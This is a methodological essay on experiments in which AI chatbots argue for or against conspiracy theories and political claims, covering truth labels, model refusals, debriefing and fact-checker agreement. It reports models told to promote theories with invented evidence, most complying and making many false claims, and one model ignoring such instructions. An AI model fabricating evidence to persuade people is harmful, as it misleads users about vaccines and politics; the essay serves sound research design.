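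A small change of wording can make a true claim false. In the early 1960s, US officials proposed Operation Northwoods, a plan to commit acts of terrorism and use them to win support for a war against Cuba, but they never carried it out. The claim "US officials planned fake Cuban attacks" is therefore true, but it becomes false if "planned" is replaced with "staged". Someone who says they believe in Operation Northwoods could mean either version. When a journalist at Semafor gave a chatbot an encyclopaedia's account of the plan, the chatbot agreed that the plan had existed, then based its argument on the fact that nobody had acted on it.

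### An AI that argues for and against conspiracy theories

*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) describes three experiments that used theories of this kind as target claims. The later version, *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, adds a fourth experiment, bringing the total sample to 3,996 American adults.

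Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and gave reasons both for believing and for doubting it. A language model checked that the answer was ambivalent and allowed one more attempt if it wasn't. Participants then rated a one-sentence version of their theory, and only those who rated it between 25 and 75 out of 100 continued. The researchers randomly assigned them to hear arguments for or against the theory, and most sent four or five messages before rating the sentence again.

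Study 1 used a model without its safeguards. Belief rose by 13.6 points when the AI argued for the theory (13.7 in the paper's first version) and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against it. The difference in size is small enough to be due to chance. But changes of 40 points or more were twice as common among people who heard arguments against their theory (16 percent) as among those who heard arguments for it (8 percent).

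Study 2 repeated the experiment with the standard version of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and the results were much the same. Belief rose by 11.9 points when the AI argued for the theory and fell by 12.9 points when it argued against it. In both studies, the instructions allowed the AI to make up evidence. In Study 3, the instructions required the same model to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Belief then rose by only 4.55 points when the AI argued for the theory, while arguments against the theory worked as well as before.

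In Studies 2 and 3, the truth advantage appeared only when the AI had to use real evidence. A false theory has less good evidence behind it than its refutation does, but this doesn't hinder a persuader who can invent evidence. Experimenters who use settled claims therefore need to report what the AI was allowed to say, since the same claims can produce a large truth advantage or none.

In Study 4, participants also wrote a mock social-media post before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share it. The proportion who would publicly support their theory fell by 23.9 percentage points after they heard arguments against it. That proportion rose by less than 9 points after they heard arguments for it, with any of the four models tested. People may be more careful with a doubtful claim when their name is attached to it, so a truth advantage can appear in an experiment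 on sharing but not in one on belief.

### Which claims did participants choose?

The automated check described earlier scored 91 percent of the chosen theories as false, 2 percent as true and the rest in between. If those shares hold for the whole sample, about 280 people discussed a theory with a middling score and about 80 discussed one scored as true. The AI did not necessarily mislead all of these people when it raised their belief.

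Theories that weren't clearly false make little difference to the average. If the 9 percent of people with such theories moved by anything from 0 to 30 points in Study 1, the other 91 percent must have moved by between 12 and 15 points to produce the overall figure of 13.6. But doubtful labels may cluster in particular topics, where they could matter a great deal. One of the researchers' groups of similar theories was about the laboratory origin of COVID-19, for which the evidence is inconclusive. Theories about the assassination of John F. Kennedy, which 178 people discussed in Study 1, are also hard to label. A congressional committee concluded in 1979 that there had probably been a conspiracy, but it relied on sound recordings that later experts rejected. Theories about a second gunman and about the CIA could deserve quite different scores.

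The small number of true theories causes another problem, which better fact-checking can't solve. When nearly every theory is false, arguing against a conspiracy theory and arguing for the truth are almost the same task. Suppose an AI moves people m points in whichever direction it argues, plus t points if that direction is towards the truth and d points if it is against a conspiracy theory.

| | AI argues for the theory | AI argues against the theory |
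|---|---|---|
| False theory | m | m + t + d |
| True theory | m + t | m + d |

With false theories only, the measured truth advantage is t + d, the effect of truth plus the effect of arguing against a conspiracy. In Study 1 this was 12.1 − 13.6 = −1.5 points. Truth might have made no difference, or it might have added 4 points while arguing against a conspiracy subtracted 5.5, perhaps because a secret plot makes a better story. There is slight evidence for this in the participants' ratings. They reported hearing more new information from the AI that promoted the theory (6.15 on a ten-point scale) than from the AI that argued against it (5.14).

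Including true theories would separate t from d. The advantage for true theories is (m + t) − (m + d), or t − d, and averaging this with the t + d for false theories leaves t. A fixed list can include equal numbers of true and false theories, as Liu and colleagues' list of twelve does, but participants who choose their own theories seldom name one that has turned out to be true.

### Participants' own theories or a fixed list

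Letting people choose the theory they discuss makes a study much more realistic. In *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues asked participants how important their theory was to their understanding of the world. Among those whose AI could use evidence, 320 people answered "very important" or higher, and their belief still fell by an average of 8 points. Few people would give that answer about a fact such as which ocean is the largest. Participants also supply their own reasons, so the AI has to address arguments that somebody finds convincing, whereas a fixed list may contain theories that the participant has never thought about.

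Asking participants to describe a conspiracy theory they believe loses many of them. The first experiment in *Just the Facts* excluded from its analysis 1,828 of the 3,988 people who began it, because they hadn't described one. Democrats made up 39 percent of those who remained and 52 percent of those who had no theory to offer. With a fixed list, everyone can rate every claim, and the experimenter can study people who reject a theory as well as people who accept it.

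Comparisons between topics also become hard to interpret. Pooling their four experiments on promoting conspiracies, Costello and colleagues found that the gap between arguing for and against a theory was 38.7 points for the theory that the 9/11 attacks were an inside job. It was 18.3 points for theories of a cover-up at Area 51, an air force base in Nevada. The theories may differ in how easy they are to argue about, but the people who choose 9/11 may also be easier to persuade than those who choose Area 51. Random assignment within each group doesn't remove that difference. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by assigning topics at random from a list.

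The wording is also hard to check in advance, because a model writes each participant's target claim a few seconds before they rate it. That leaves no time for the reading test or the search for two sources that a fixed list allows. In the second experiment in *Just the Facts*, the researchers excluded 88 people who said the summary of their belief was inaccurate. Summaries also tend to include the participant's own evidence, so someone who stops believing a point about melting steel could lower their rating without giving up the theory. Costello and colleagues tested this by leaving such details out of the summary for some participants, and belief fell by about as much as before.

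A mixed design could keep much of the realism. The experimenter might collect theories from one group of participants, check and rewrite the common ones, and have a second group choose from the resulting list. The claims would still come from people who believe them, but each would have a truth label and tested wording before the experiment began.

### When the AI refuses

Safety training can make a model refuse to argue for some claims, and the experiment then doesn't measure persuasion. The fourth experiment by Costello and colleagues compared four leading models of the time, each with its standard safeguards and with permission to invent evidence.

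| Model told to promote the theory | Change in belief | Conversations in which it tried | Share of its supporting claims scored as false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | 97% | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | 94% | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | 88% | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | 21.4% | 3.6% |

When instructed to promote the theory, GPT-5.2 argued against it in 62.5 percent of conversations and refused outright in another 15.6 percent. The 14-point fall therefore mostly measures how well GPT-5.2 argues against conspiracy theories, and is very weak evidence of how persuasive the model would be if it tried to promote them.

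Occasional refusals can have a large effect on the average change in belief. In Study 3, the model told to be truthful didn't try to promote the theory in 14.8 percent of conversations, and belief fell by 14.4 points in those. If x is the average rise in the other conversations, then 0.852x − 0.148 × 14.4 = 4.55, so x is about 7.8 points. The instruction to be truthful thus seems to have cut the effect from 11.9 points to 7.8 even when the model tried to promote the theory, and the refusals lowered the average further to 4.55.

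Refusals are most misleading when the AI refuses to argue for some claims more often than others. Suppose an AI raises belief in a false theory by 20 points when it argues for the theory, and lowers belief by 15 points when it ignores its instructions and argues against it. It promotes 95 percent of theories about historical events but 30 percent of theories about vaccines. The average effect is 0.95 × 20 − 0.05 × 15 = 18.25 points for history, and 0.30 × 20 − 0.70 × 15 = −4.5 points for vaccines. An experimenter who didn't read the conversations might conclude that people are gullible about history and sensible about medicine, even though people in this example are equally easy to persuade about both.

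Leaving out the refusals creates a new bias, because a model that refuses to promote the most absurd theories will promote only the more plausible ones, while the AI assigned to argue against the theories does so for all of them. Costello and colleagues therefore worked out, for each theory, whether the model would also have followed the opposite instruction. They then compared both directions of argument on theories that the model would promote. In Study 3, the truth advantage on those theories was about 3 points, with an uncertainty range that extended almost to zero.

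The same difficulty affects true theories, which an AI may be reluctant to argue against. The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that, in the experiments in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), an AI failed to talk people out of believing in conspiracies that really happened, such as MK-Ultra. This result is encouraging, but it has two possible explanations. Participants may have resisted bad arguments against a true claim, or the AI may have conceded that the claim was true and never argued against it, much as it conceded that Operation Northwoods had existed. Only a record of what the AI tried to do in each conversation can distinguish these explanations.

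### Why the dialogues reduce belief

These conversations seem to work mainly through facts and reasoned argument rather than charm or stamina, so the evidence behind a claim probably affects the result. *Just the Facts* tested which parts of the conversation were necessary. In its first experiment, the standard dialogue lowered belief by 10.9 points. Costello and colleagues then changed one feature at a time. They warned participants that the AI would try to persuade them, presented the exchange as a debate, halved the length of the AI's answers, or told the AI to inform people without trying to change their minds. Belief still fell by 9.1 to 13.8 points. When they told the AI to persuade without facts or reasoned argument, belief fell by only 3.8 points.

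In the second experiment, a single message lowered belief by 11.8 points, the full dialogue by 14.6, and a chat about an unrelated subject by 1.4. Most of the effect therefore didn't need a conversation. The comparisons in the first experiment could reliably detect only differences of six or seven points, so charm or persistence may still have a smaller effect. The version without facts also lost its sources and precise details, so it is difficult to say which of these mattered most.

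This suggests that well-documented subjects give an AI more evidence to use. But belief can also fall when a theory hasn't been disproved. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, ran the experiment within days of the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 and the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Almost nothing was known about the motives of Trump's attacker. The AI still lowered belief in participants' theories by about 7 points in each case compared with a chat about something else. It also lowered belief more than a list of the facts available at the time, by 5.6 points for Trump and 6.5 for Kirk.

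Few facts were available about the first shooting, so the AI relied less on evidence and more on advising people to wait for it. This may have been good advice, because lowering belief in an unsupported theory can make people more accurate even before anyone has disproved it, as the formula for uncertain claims allows. But the fall in belief was the same kind of measurement that the other experiments recorded for the moon landing, and it can't show that a theory is false. An AI that urged caution about a real conspiracy in its first week might well have produced the same result.

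### False beliefs about health

An experiment that promotes a false claim about vaccines could lead someone to skip a vaccination. A researcher can leave the most dangerous claims off a fixed list, but can't do this when participants choose their own theories. In Study 1 on promoting conspiracies, 101 of the 1,092 participants chose a theory about COVID-19. When the AI argued for those theories, belief rose by 20.5 points, well above the average for all topics.

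The case for running such experiments depends on the debriefing. Costello and colleagues first told everyone who had heard arguments for a theory that the AI might have used false or made-up information. A fresh AI then went through the earlier conversation with them and rebutted each false claim. In Study 1, belief fell by 17.7 points and ended 5.8 points below where it had started. The rise and fall don't quite add up to this difference, probably because the paper adjusts some averages for starting belief. Ending below the starting point is better than returning to the original uncertainty when a theory is false, but for the few theories that were true, it may have left people further from the truth than before.

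Ordinary debriefings are much less thorough and often fail, as Clayton, Porter and colleagues (2024) found in *Improving debriefing practices for participants in social science experiments*. Misinformation about COVID-19 vaccines raised vaccine hesitancy by 14.3 percentage points compared with harmless material. When people received a standard debriefing before the final questions, hesitancy was still 8.4 points higher, and the difference between the two figures could have been due to chance. The same kind of debriefing worked fairly well for harmless myths, such as the idea that toilets flush in opposite directions in the two hemispheres, but this doesn't guarantee that it will work for vaccine misinformation.

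Clayton and colleagues had better results by giving participants a detailed fact-check straight after the final questions, then requiring them to tick a box acknowledging that they had seen false information. In two experiments, this made beliefs more accurate by over two points on a seven-point scale, while the standard debriefing had no detectable effect. Some participants may have given the answer they had just agreed to without believing it, and the researchers didn't follow up with them.

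One of their corrections was doubtful. Participants who had read about the origins of COVID-19 had to affirm a text that included "There is no evidence that COVID-19 was created in a Chinese lab." That statement is too firm for an unresolved question. The text could have said that the story they read was false and that scientists had not established where the virus came from.

Evidence on how long the effects of a debriefing last comes mainly from studies of invented news and false memories. Greene and Murphy (2023), in *Debriefing works*, recontacted 1,547 people a week after showing them made-up stories about COVID-19 and explaining that the stories were false. Average belief had fallen from 28.9 to 20.6 out of 100. The researchers had randomly chosen which stories each person saw first, so they could also compare those stories with false ones the person had never seen. People rated the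 debunked stories at 18.9 and the new ones at 22.1, so the first exposure had not left a story more believable than an unfamiliar one a week after the debriefing.

The correction didn't persuade everyone. One false story claimed that the developers of an Irish contact-tracing app had worked for Cambridge Analytica, a firm known for misusing personal data. After a second debriefing, 21.6 percent of participants still said they believed it. Participants also continued to remember some stories they no longer believed. For ethical reasons, Greene and Murphy had no comparison group without a debriefing, so some of the fall in belief may have come from forgetting. *Unringing the bell*, a study that planted detailed false memories, likewise found very few false memories or beliefs three days after its debriefing, but only 101 of its 123 participants answered the follow-up.

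These studies corrected a news story or a suggested memory, whereas a chatbot builds its case around the participant's own reasons. Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026), in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, doubt that debriefings designed for a single message are adequate for such conversations. They also note that some participants grow angry with the AI and may end up more attached to their theory. One participant in the 2024 experiments told the chatbot that they were "sick of talking to a pile of wires".

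Costello and colleagues corrected one conversation with another, which may suit this kind of persuasion better, but they took the last rating in the same session. In the 2024 experiments, the effect of arguing against conspiracy theories lasted for two months. If the effect of arguing for a false theory lasts as long, and the correction fades sooner, people could drift back towards a belief that the experiment gave them. Researchers could check for this by measuring belief again after a week and after two months, and could repeat the correction for anyone whose belief had risen above its starting level. For claims about vaccines or medicines, it would be safer to do this in a small trial before exposing hundreds of people.

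## Contested political claims

Evidence can settle a claim about vaccines even while the public still argues about it. Many political claims, however, stay open because experts also disagree, or because part of the claim isn't a matter of evidence. Experimenters can still label part of most political statements as true or false, but they must first separate it from the rest.

### Taking a statement apart

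In April 2025 the British government raised the minimum wage for workers aged 21 and over from £11.44 to £12.21 an hour. Suppose participants have to rate this statement: "The government was wrong to raise the minimum wage to £12.21 in April 2025, because the rise has cost jobs and will keep prices high for years."

| Part of the statement | Kind | What would settle it | Truth label |
|---|---|---|---|
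| The minimum wage rose to £12.21 in April 2025 | Checkable figure | The regulations | True, for workers aged 21 and over |
| The rise has cost jobs | Causal claim | A comparison with what would have happened without the rise | A probability, unless the estimates agree |
| It will keep prices high for years | Forecast | Later price data, and a definition of "high" | None yet |
| The government was wrong | Value judgement | No evidence could | None |

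Official figures can show whether employment fell after April 2025. But employers' National Insurance contributions, a tax on payrolls, went up in the same month, and nobody can observe what employment would have been with the tax rise alone. The wording is also too loose, since the loss of a single job would make the claim true. Some causal claims can still be labelled true or false. Researchers could settle whether the MMR vaccine causes autism by comparing more than a million vaccinated and unvaccinated children, but they have no second British economy in which only the tax went up.

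People can accept the same estimate of jobs lost and wages gained and still disagree about whether the exchange was worth it, because that is a value judgement. Uscinski (2015), in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking (Is Still Naìve)*, similarly separates verifiable facts from claims about the future and contestable claims about causes.

If an AI lowers a participant's rating of the whole statement from 70 to 50, the experimenter can't tell which part the participant has changed their mind about. Participants' views of the parts also affect one another. Someone who comes to like the policy may lower their estimate of the job losses without seeing any evidence on jobs. Rating each part separately would help, but only the rating of the wage figure could be used straight away to measure a shift in false belief.

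### Attitudes in the large persuasion studies

The largest experiments on AI and politics use statements about what the government ought to do. Hackenburg and colleagues had 19 language models argue for one of 707 positions on British political issues. Their three studies had 76,977 participants in total, but 42,357 different people, because some took part more than once. Participants rated their agreement on a three-question scale from 0 to 100 before and after talking with the AI for an average of nine minutes.

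GPT-4o wrote most of the positions, four on each of 90 sub-topics, with two leaning left and two leaning right to keep the set politically balanced. The researchers added topics from the polling company YouGov and removed unclear or unsuitable statements by hand. The set covers a much wider range of subjects than a dozen claims could, but every position is a matter of attitude, so a shift in these ratings can't count as a shift in false belief.

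Hackenburg and colleagues therefore checked the accuracy of the AI's claims separately. An AI fact-checker scored each factual claim from 0 to 100, and 81 percent of the claims scored above 50. Less accurate conversations tended to be more persuasive. Telling the models to concentrate on facts and evidence made them 27 percent more persuasive than simply telling them to persuade. But with the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, only 62 percent of claims were accurate under that instruction, compared with 78 percent under the others.

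Changes in how developers or researchers had trained the models mostly followed the same pattern.

| Change | Effect on persuasion (points) | Effect on the share of accurate claims (points) |
|---|---|---|
| A second model picks the most persuasive of several replies (Llama models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Newer instead of older version of GPT-4o | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Further training on persuasive conversations (Llama models) | +0.3, could be chance | +4.9 |
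| Instruction to use made-up information (largest Llama model) | −0.7, could be chance | −2.5 |

The last two rows are evidence against the idea that false claims caused the persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that inaccurate claims added nothing to persuasion once they controlled for the total number of claims. They think inaccuracy is more likely to be a by-product of including more information than a cause of persuasion. However, the instruction to invent information is a weak test of this because it changed the model's accuracy so little.

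In the most persuasive conditions, the AI made 22.5 checkable claims per conversation and 30 percent were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16 percent on average. That is roughly seven inaccurate claims instead of one, and about sixteen accurate claims instead of five. These figures do not measure what participants believed afterwards. A participant who believed every claim would have picked up many more falsehoods and many more truths, while one who kept only a general impression might have picked up neither. Participants said they had learned more from the conversations with more claims, but people can feel they have learned something whether or not it is true.

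A small addition to the design would measure belief directly. After each conversation, the experimenter could choose one inaccurate claim the AI had made and ask both the participant and someone in the control group to rate it. Participants couldn't rate the claim beforehand, because nobody knows what the AI will say, so the experiment would need more people.

### Scoring facts and opinions side by side

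In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) asked 304 American adults to each judge 12 factual claims and 12 opinions, drawn from pools of 120. The factual claims came from questions people had looked up online, such as where the 2016 Summer Olympics took place. The opinions came from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue with them. Participants rated each statement from 0 to 100, read one AI message about it and rated it again.

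The researchers scored both tasks with one formula:

shift towards the AI = a × (rating after − rating before)

Here a is +1 if the AI supported the statement and −1 if it opposed it. Unlike the sign in the false-belief shift, a does not depend on whether the claim is true. The table applies both scores to changes of ten points and leaves out the control group for simplicity.

| Statement | AI's side | Change in rating | Shift towards the AI | False-belief shift |
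|---|---|---|---|---|
| True factual claim | For | +10 | +10 | −10 |
| False factual claim | Against | −10 | +10 | −10 |
| False factual claim | For | +10 | +10 | +10 |
| Opinion | For | +10 | +10 | Undefined |

The case in the third row never occurred, because Wu and colleagues had the AI give the correct answer to every factual question. Participants moved 15.4 points towards the AI on facts, which made them more accurate, and 10.9 points on opinions, which only made them agree with it more. The share of people on the AI's side rose from 63.3 to 80.0 percent for facts and from 50.0 to 65.2 percent for opinions. For facts, this is also the share who were right, but the opinion questions had no right answer.

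Wu and colleagues suggest that people are more receptive when a claim can be verified. But the AI argued for the correct answer in only one of the two tasks, so the 4.5-point difference could partly arise because correct answers are easier to argue for persuasively. If the AI had argued for the wrong answer to half of the factual questions, the experiment could have separated the two explanations and also measured false belief.

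### Fact-checkers' verdicts as labels

Experimenters who want real political claims with truth labels often take both from fact-checking organisations. Uscinski and Butler criticise how fact-checkers handle compound sentences and predictions. They also think such practices assume that facts are unambiguous, which leaves no room for genuine political debate about them. On this view, fact-checkers who rule on a contested claim can be taking one side of an argument while presenting their verdict as a measurement.

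Michelle Amazeen replied in *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking* (2015) that the criticism generalised too far and rested partly on anecdotes without numbers. Her own study found that different fact-checkers reached highly consistent verdicts. Uscinski answered that fact-checkers might agree because they share political biases, not because their verdicts are correct.

Uscinski is right that agreement alone can't prove accuracy, since human checkers can share mistakes just as AI fact-checkers can. If two organisations each mislabel 10 percent of true-or-false claims, they will agree on 82 percent of claims when their errors are unrelated (0.9² + 0.1²), and on every claim when they make the same errors. Disagreement is more informative, because if two checkers give opposite labels to a claim that is either true or false, one of them must be wrong.

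How much fact-checkers disagree depends heavily on how researchers count disagreement. Chloe Lim, then a doctoral student at Stanford, compared PolitiFact with the Washington Post's Fact Checker on statements by candidates in the 2016 US election. Marginal Revolution's *Checking how fact-checkers check?* (2017), a blog post about her draft, quotes a Cohen's kappa of 0.52, which Lim considered much too low by the standards of social science. Poynter (2017), which trains journalists and covers fact-checking, looked at the individual ratings. On a five-step scale, none of the roughly 70 claims that both organisations checked was rated "true" by one and "false" by the other. When Lim divided the scale into a true half and a false half, the organisations put 15 claims in opposite halves, but many of those ratings were only one step apart in the middle of the scale.

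That result is reassuring for readers of fact-checks, but an experimenter who needs a two-way label has to choose a cutoff on the scale. If two organisations give opposite labels to 15 of 71 claims, at least about 10.5 percent of their labels must be wrong, and more if they ever make the same mistake. With errors spread evenly over both labels, a measured truth advantage would be at most 79 percent of the real one, assuming that persuasion depends only on whether a claim is really true. Amazeen found higher agreement partly because she treated every degree of inaccuracy as the same. That is reasonable for asking whether a statement contains any inaccuracy, but it groups small exaggerations with complete inventions.

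In a much larger comparison, *“Fact-checking” fact checkers*, Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023) matched 749 claims that both Snopes and PolitiFact had checked between 2016 and 2022. After going through every case by hand, they found only one real conflict. The two organisations gave identical ratings to 69.6 percent of the claims. Of the 228 differences, 98 came from their different rating scales, 59 from a different focus and 57 from claims that were similar but not the same. For example, Snopes rated a claim that members of Congress had voted themselves a 21 percent pay rise as false, while PolitiFact rated it "mostly false" because the budgets for their offices had gone up.

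An experimenter who downloads the ratings doesn't benefit from that reading. Before the adjustments, the two organisations differed on 25.8 percent of the matched claims, even with "mostly true" counted as true and "mostly false" as false. Some of these differences come from categories such as "satire" and "miscaptioned", which don't fit on a scale of truth. A label copied from a sound verdict may be wrong for the sentence that participants see.

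*Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* (Markowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2023) compared how PolitiFact and the Washington Post rated statements Donald Trump made as president. Here too, the fact-checkers agreed more on whether a statement was false (almost completely) than on how false it was (only moderately). The design made agreement on whether a statement was false more likely, because the Post's database contained only statements it had already judged false or misleading.

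Agreement also seems to depend on the subject. In an earlier study described by Lee and colleagues, Morgan Marietta and others compared how three fact-checkers handled climate change, the national debt and the influence of racism. The checkers agreed that climate change exists but disagreed about the consequences of the debt, and only PolitiFact had assessed claims about racism. Verdicts are thus most dependable at the two ends of the scale and on questions that scientists have settled. An experimenter can use claims that two organisations have independently called plainly true or plainly false, but this excludes many of the claims that people argue about most.

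### Which claims get checked

Fact-checkers have limited time and sensibly choose which claims to check, so even perfect verdicts would not cover a random sample of political speech. PolitiFact looks for verifiable statements that seem misleading or significant and that people are likely to repeat. FactCheck.org usually stops working on a claim once it appears to be true. According to *Fact-checking what matters* (2026), some fact-checkers in Europe, Africa and the Middle East have been testing a model that ranks claims by the harm they might do.

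True claims are scarce as a result. Lee and colleagues found that only 10.95 percent of PolitiFact's verdicts were "true" or "mostly true", against 28.65 percent at Snopes. The true claims that do appear may also be unusually hard to believe, because somebody found them doubtful enough to investigate. If so, an experimenter who compares them with false claims from the same database will measure a smaller truth advantage than they would for ordinary political statements.

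Fact-checkers' choice of which claims to check can also create a false difference between parties. Suppose politicians from two parties each make 1,000 claims, of which 100 are false. Fact-checkers examine 200 claims from the governing party and find 80 false ones, but examine only 50 from the opposition and find 20. Their database contains four times as many falsehoods from the governing party, although both parties were equally inaccurate. An experimenter who draws false claims from it at random will mostly get claims that favor the government, and may conclude that the government's supporters are easier to mislead.

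The amount of fact-checking also varies by place and time. Lee and colleagues found surges in fact-checking around the 2020 US election and the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. *Vast gaps in fact-checking across the U.S. allow politicians to elude scrutiny*, from the Duke Reporters' Lab, reports that state and local fact-checkers checked about 1,300 claims between January and Election Day 2022, while thousands more went unchecked. The lab's *2026 census* counts 437 fact-checking projects, down from 464 in 2024, so it may become harder to find a second fact-checker's verdict on the same claim.

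### Answers that express loyalty

Even when a claim is labelled correctly, a wrong answer may not reflect a false belief. In January 2017, Brian Schaffner and Samantha Luks showed Americans two unlabelled photographs, one of the crowd at Barack Obama's 2009 inauguration and one of the visibly smaller crowd at Donald Trump's. They asked some participants which photograph had more people in it. Among Trump voters, 15 percent chose the smaller crowd, compared with 2 percent of Clinton voters. Some of these Trump voters had probably recognised the photographs and chose Trump's to support him, even though they could see that the crowd was smaller. Researchers call this expressive responding or partisan cheerleading.

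Two studies from 2015 tried to measure this by paying for accuracy. John Bullock, Alan Gerber, Seth Hill and Gregory Huber asked Democrats and Republicans factual questions on which the parties tend to differ, such as how unemployment had changed under a particular president. Small payments for correct answers reduced the gap between the parties by about 55 to 60 percent. When the researchers also paid a smaller amount for answering "don't know", the gap shrank by about 80 percent. A 30-point gap, for example, would fall to about 12 points with payments for correct answers alone and to about 6 with both payments. In separate experiments on economic conditions, Markus Prior, Gaurav Sood and Kabir Khanna found that incentives for accuracy reduced partisan bias by roughly half.

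A simple model shows why paying for "don't know" makes such a difference. Let m be the payment for a correct answer and v the value, in money, of the satisfaction a person gets from giving their party's answer. Suppose they think another answer is right with probability p and their party's answer is right with probability r. They will give up the party's answer for the other one only if

(p − r) × m > v

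Someone who has no idea, so that p equals r, will keep giving the party's answer however large the payment for a correct answer. With four options and a payment of one dollar, a blind guess is worth 25 cents. If loyalty is worth another 10 cents, the party's answer is worth 35 cents, so that person will admit ignorance if offered 40 cents for "don't know". The extra reduction that Bullock and colleagues found therefore suggests that many partisan answers come from people who don't know the facts, as well as from people who know them and won't say so.

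Researchers still dispute what the payments reveal. People paid for correct answers may give the answer they expect the researcher to count as correct, even if they don't believe it. Payment may also make people think harder or look things up, which changes their answers by changing what they know. Adam Berinsky (2018) tried several other ways to discourage expressive answers about two rumours, that Obama is a Muslim and that people in the federal government knew about the 9/11 attacks in advance. These made very little difference, so most people who endorsed the rumours seemed to believe them. Erik Peterson and Shanto Iyengar (2021) still found sizeable gaps between the parties when they paid participants for accuracy and let them search for information.

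These results may be consistent with each other. Few people hold a firm view on how unemployment moved under a past president, so their party's answer is a convenient guess that they will give up for a dollar. By contrast, people may have heard and repeated a rumour about a president's religion for years. If so, no single percentage can correct every political survey for expressive answers, and experimenters have to test the claims they plan to use.

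A before-and-after design removes some of the effect of party loyalty. If loyalty adds 15 points to both of a participant's ratings, it cancels out of the belief shift. But an argument about politics may make people more conscious of their party than the control group's chat about cats and dogs does. A measured shift of 10 points could then consist of 6 points of belief and 4 of extra loyalty. To separate the two, the experimenter could offer a random half of each group a payment for accuracy on the final rating, announced only after the conversation so that it can't affect how people listen. For ratings from 0 to 100, a payment that falls with the squared error is best, because participants then earn most on average by reporting exactly what they believe.

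Payments also complicate comparisons between facts and opinions. Wu and colleagues gave participants a bonus for accuracy on the factual claims but could offer nothing similar for opinions. Participants therefore had a financial reason to follow a trusted AI on facts but not on opinions, which could partly explain the larger shift on facts.

### Workable compromises

An experimenter can stay close to a political dispute by asking about an official statistic that people cite in it. The claim should name the source and the edition, because agencies revise their figures. In September 2025, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated that it had overcounted American jobs the previous March by 911,000. A claim about job growth that was correct by the August tables could be wrong by the September ones. The claim "In its report of 1 August 2025, the Bureau put the unemployment rate at 4.2 percent"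 keeps the same truth value after any revision. However, participants who distrust the agency can accept that it published the number without believing the number, so a second question should ask what they think the rate really was.

Claims about specific events avoid most problems with revision. In June 2025 the House of Commons voted by 314 to 291 for a bill to allow assisted dying in England and Wales. People disagree deeply about the bill, but the result of the vote is in the parliamentary record. An AI could mislead participants about the result, the bill's safeguards or which patients would qualify, and the experimenter could check each claim against the record or a dated version of the bill. Claims about a bill's contents are probably more useful than claims about the vote, since they give persuaders something to argue about and believing them may change people's view of the policy.

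The set also needs equal numbers of claims congenial to each party, meaning claims its supporters would like to be true. This balance must hold separately for the true claims and the false ones. Suppose an AI moves people 14 points towards true claims and 10 towards false ones, plus 4 more if the claim is congenial to their party. The sample is all Democrats, and 80 percent of the true claims but only 20 percent of the false ones are congenial to them. The AI then moves people an average of 14 + 0.8 × 4 = 17.2 points towards true claims and 10 + 0.2 × 4 = 10.8 towards false ones, a difference of 6.4 points. If half of each group were congenial to Democrats, the difference would be the correct 16 − 12 = 4 points.

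Researchers' guesses about which party a claim suits are unreliable, so a norming study should ask supporters of each party how good or bad the claim would be for their side if it were true. The list should be balanced in the strength of its claims as well as their number, because six mild embarrassments for one party don't offset six serious accusations against the other. A balanced list allows a fair comparison of how people respond to congenial and uncongenial claims, but it can't show which party's supporters meet more falsehoods in everyday life, because the balance is artificial.

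For claims that stay uncertain, the experimenter can use graded labels. Fact-checkers' grades are no better as probabilities than an AI's accuracy scores, since PolitiFact's "half true" means that a statement is partly accurate but leaves out important details. Where the evidence is divided, as it may be on how many jobs are lost to a higher minimum wage, economists on a panel with different political views could each estimate the probability that a precisely worded claim is true. The experimenter could then calculate the change in expected squared error using the lowest and highest estimates, and conclude that the AI misled people only if the error increases in both cases.

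Participants can also rate the policy in the same session, on a separate scale. In the minimum-wage example, an AI might convince people that the rate had risen to £14 an hour and also make them less supportive of the rise. To test whether the false figure changed their attitude, the experimenter could have the AI give a random half of the participants the same argument with the correct figure, then compare how much each half's policy ratings changed.

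## Starting beliefs and room for change

Even when an experimenter labels every claim correctly, differences in participants' starting beliefs can create an apparent truth advantage. The same AI might shift belief in one claim by 18 points and in another by 2 simply because participants started at different places on the scale.

### Floors and ceilings

On a scale from 0 to 100, a claim that participants rate at 8 can rise by 92 points but fall by only 8, so an AI that argues against it can barely lower the rating, however good its arguments are. This is a floor effect. A claim that starts at 92 has the opposite problem, a ceiling effect.

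Suppose an AI always closes one-fifth of the gap between a participant's rating and the end of the scale it is arguing for, whether or not the claim is true.

| Starting belief | Room to rise | Room to fall | Shift when the AI argues for the claim | Shift when it argues against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 92 | 8 | +18.4 | −1.6 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | +10 | −10 |
| 92 | 8 | 92 | +1.6 | −18.4 |

If the claim at 8 is false, the AI moves people 1.6 points towards the truth and 18.4 points away from it, which gives an apparent truth advantage of −16.8 points. A true claim at 92 gives the same result. Popular misconceptions have the opposite effect, because a false claim that starts at 80 can fall by 16 points but rise by only 4. An experimenter could therefore find an advantage for falsehood by using well-known facts, or an advantage for truth by using popular misconceptions.

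Dividing the average shift by the average room gives 20 percent in every row, which correctly shows that truth made no difference. But this works only if persuasion is proportional to room. People near one end of the scale may be there because they know something about the claim, and they could resist persuasion more than their distance from the other end suggests. Dividing averages is also safer than dividing each person's shift by their own room, because a move from 98 to 99 would count as 50 percent.

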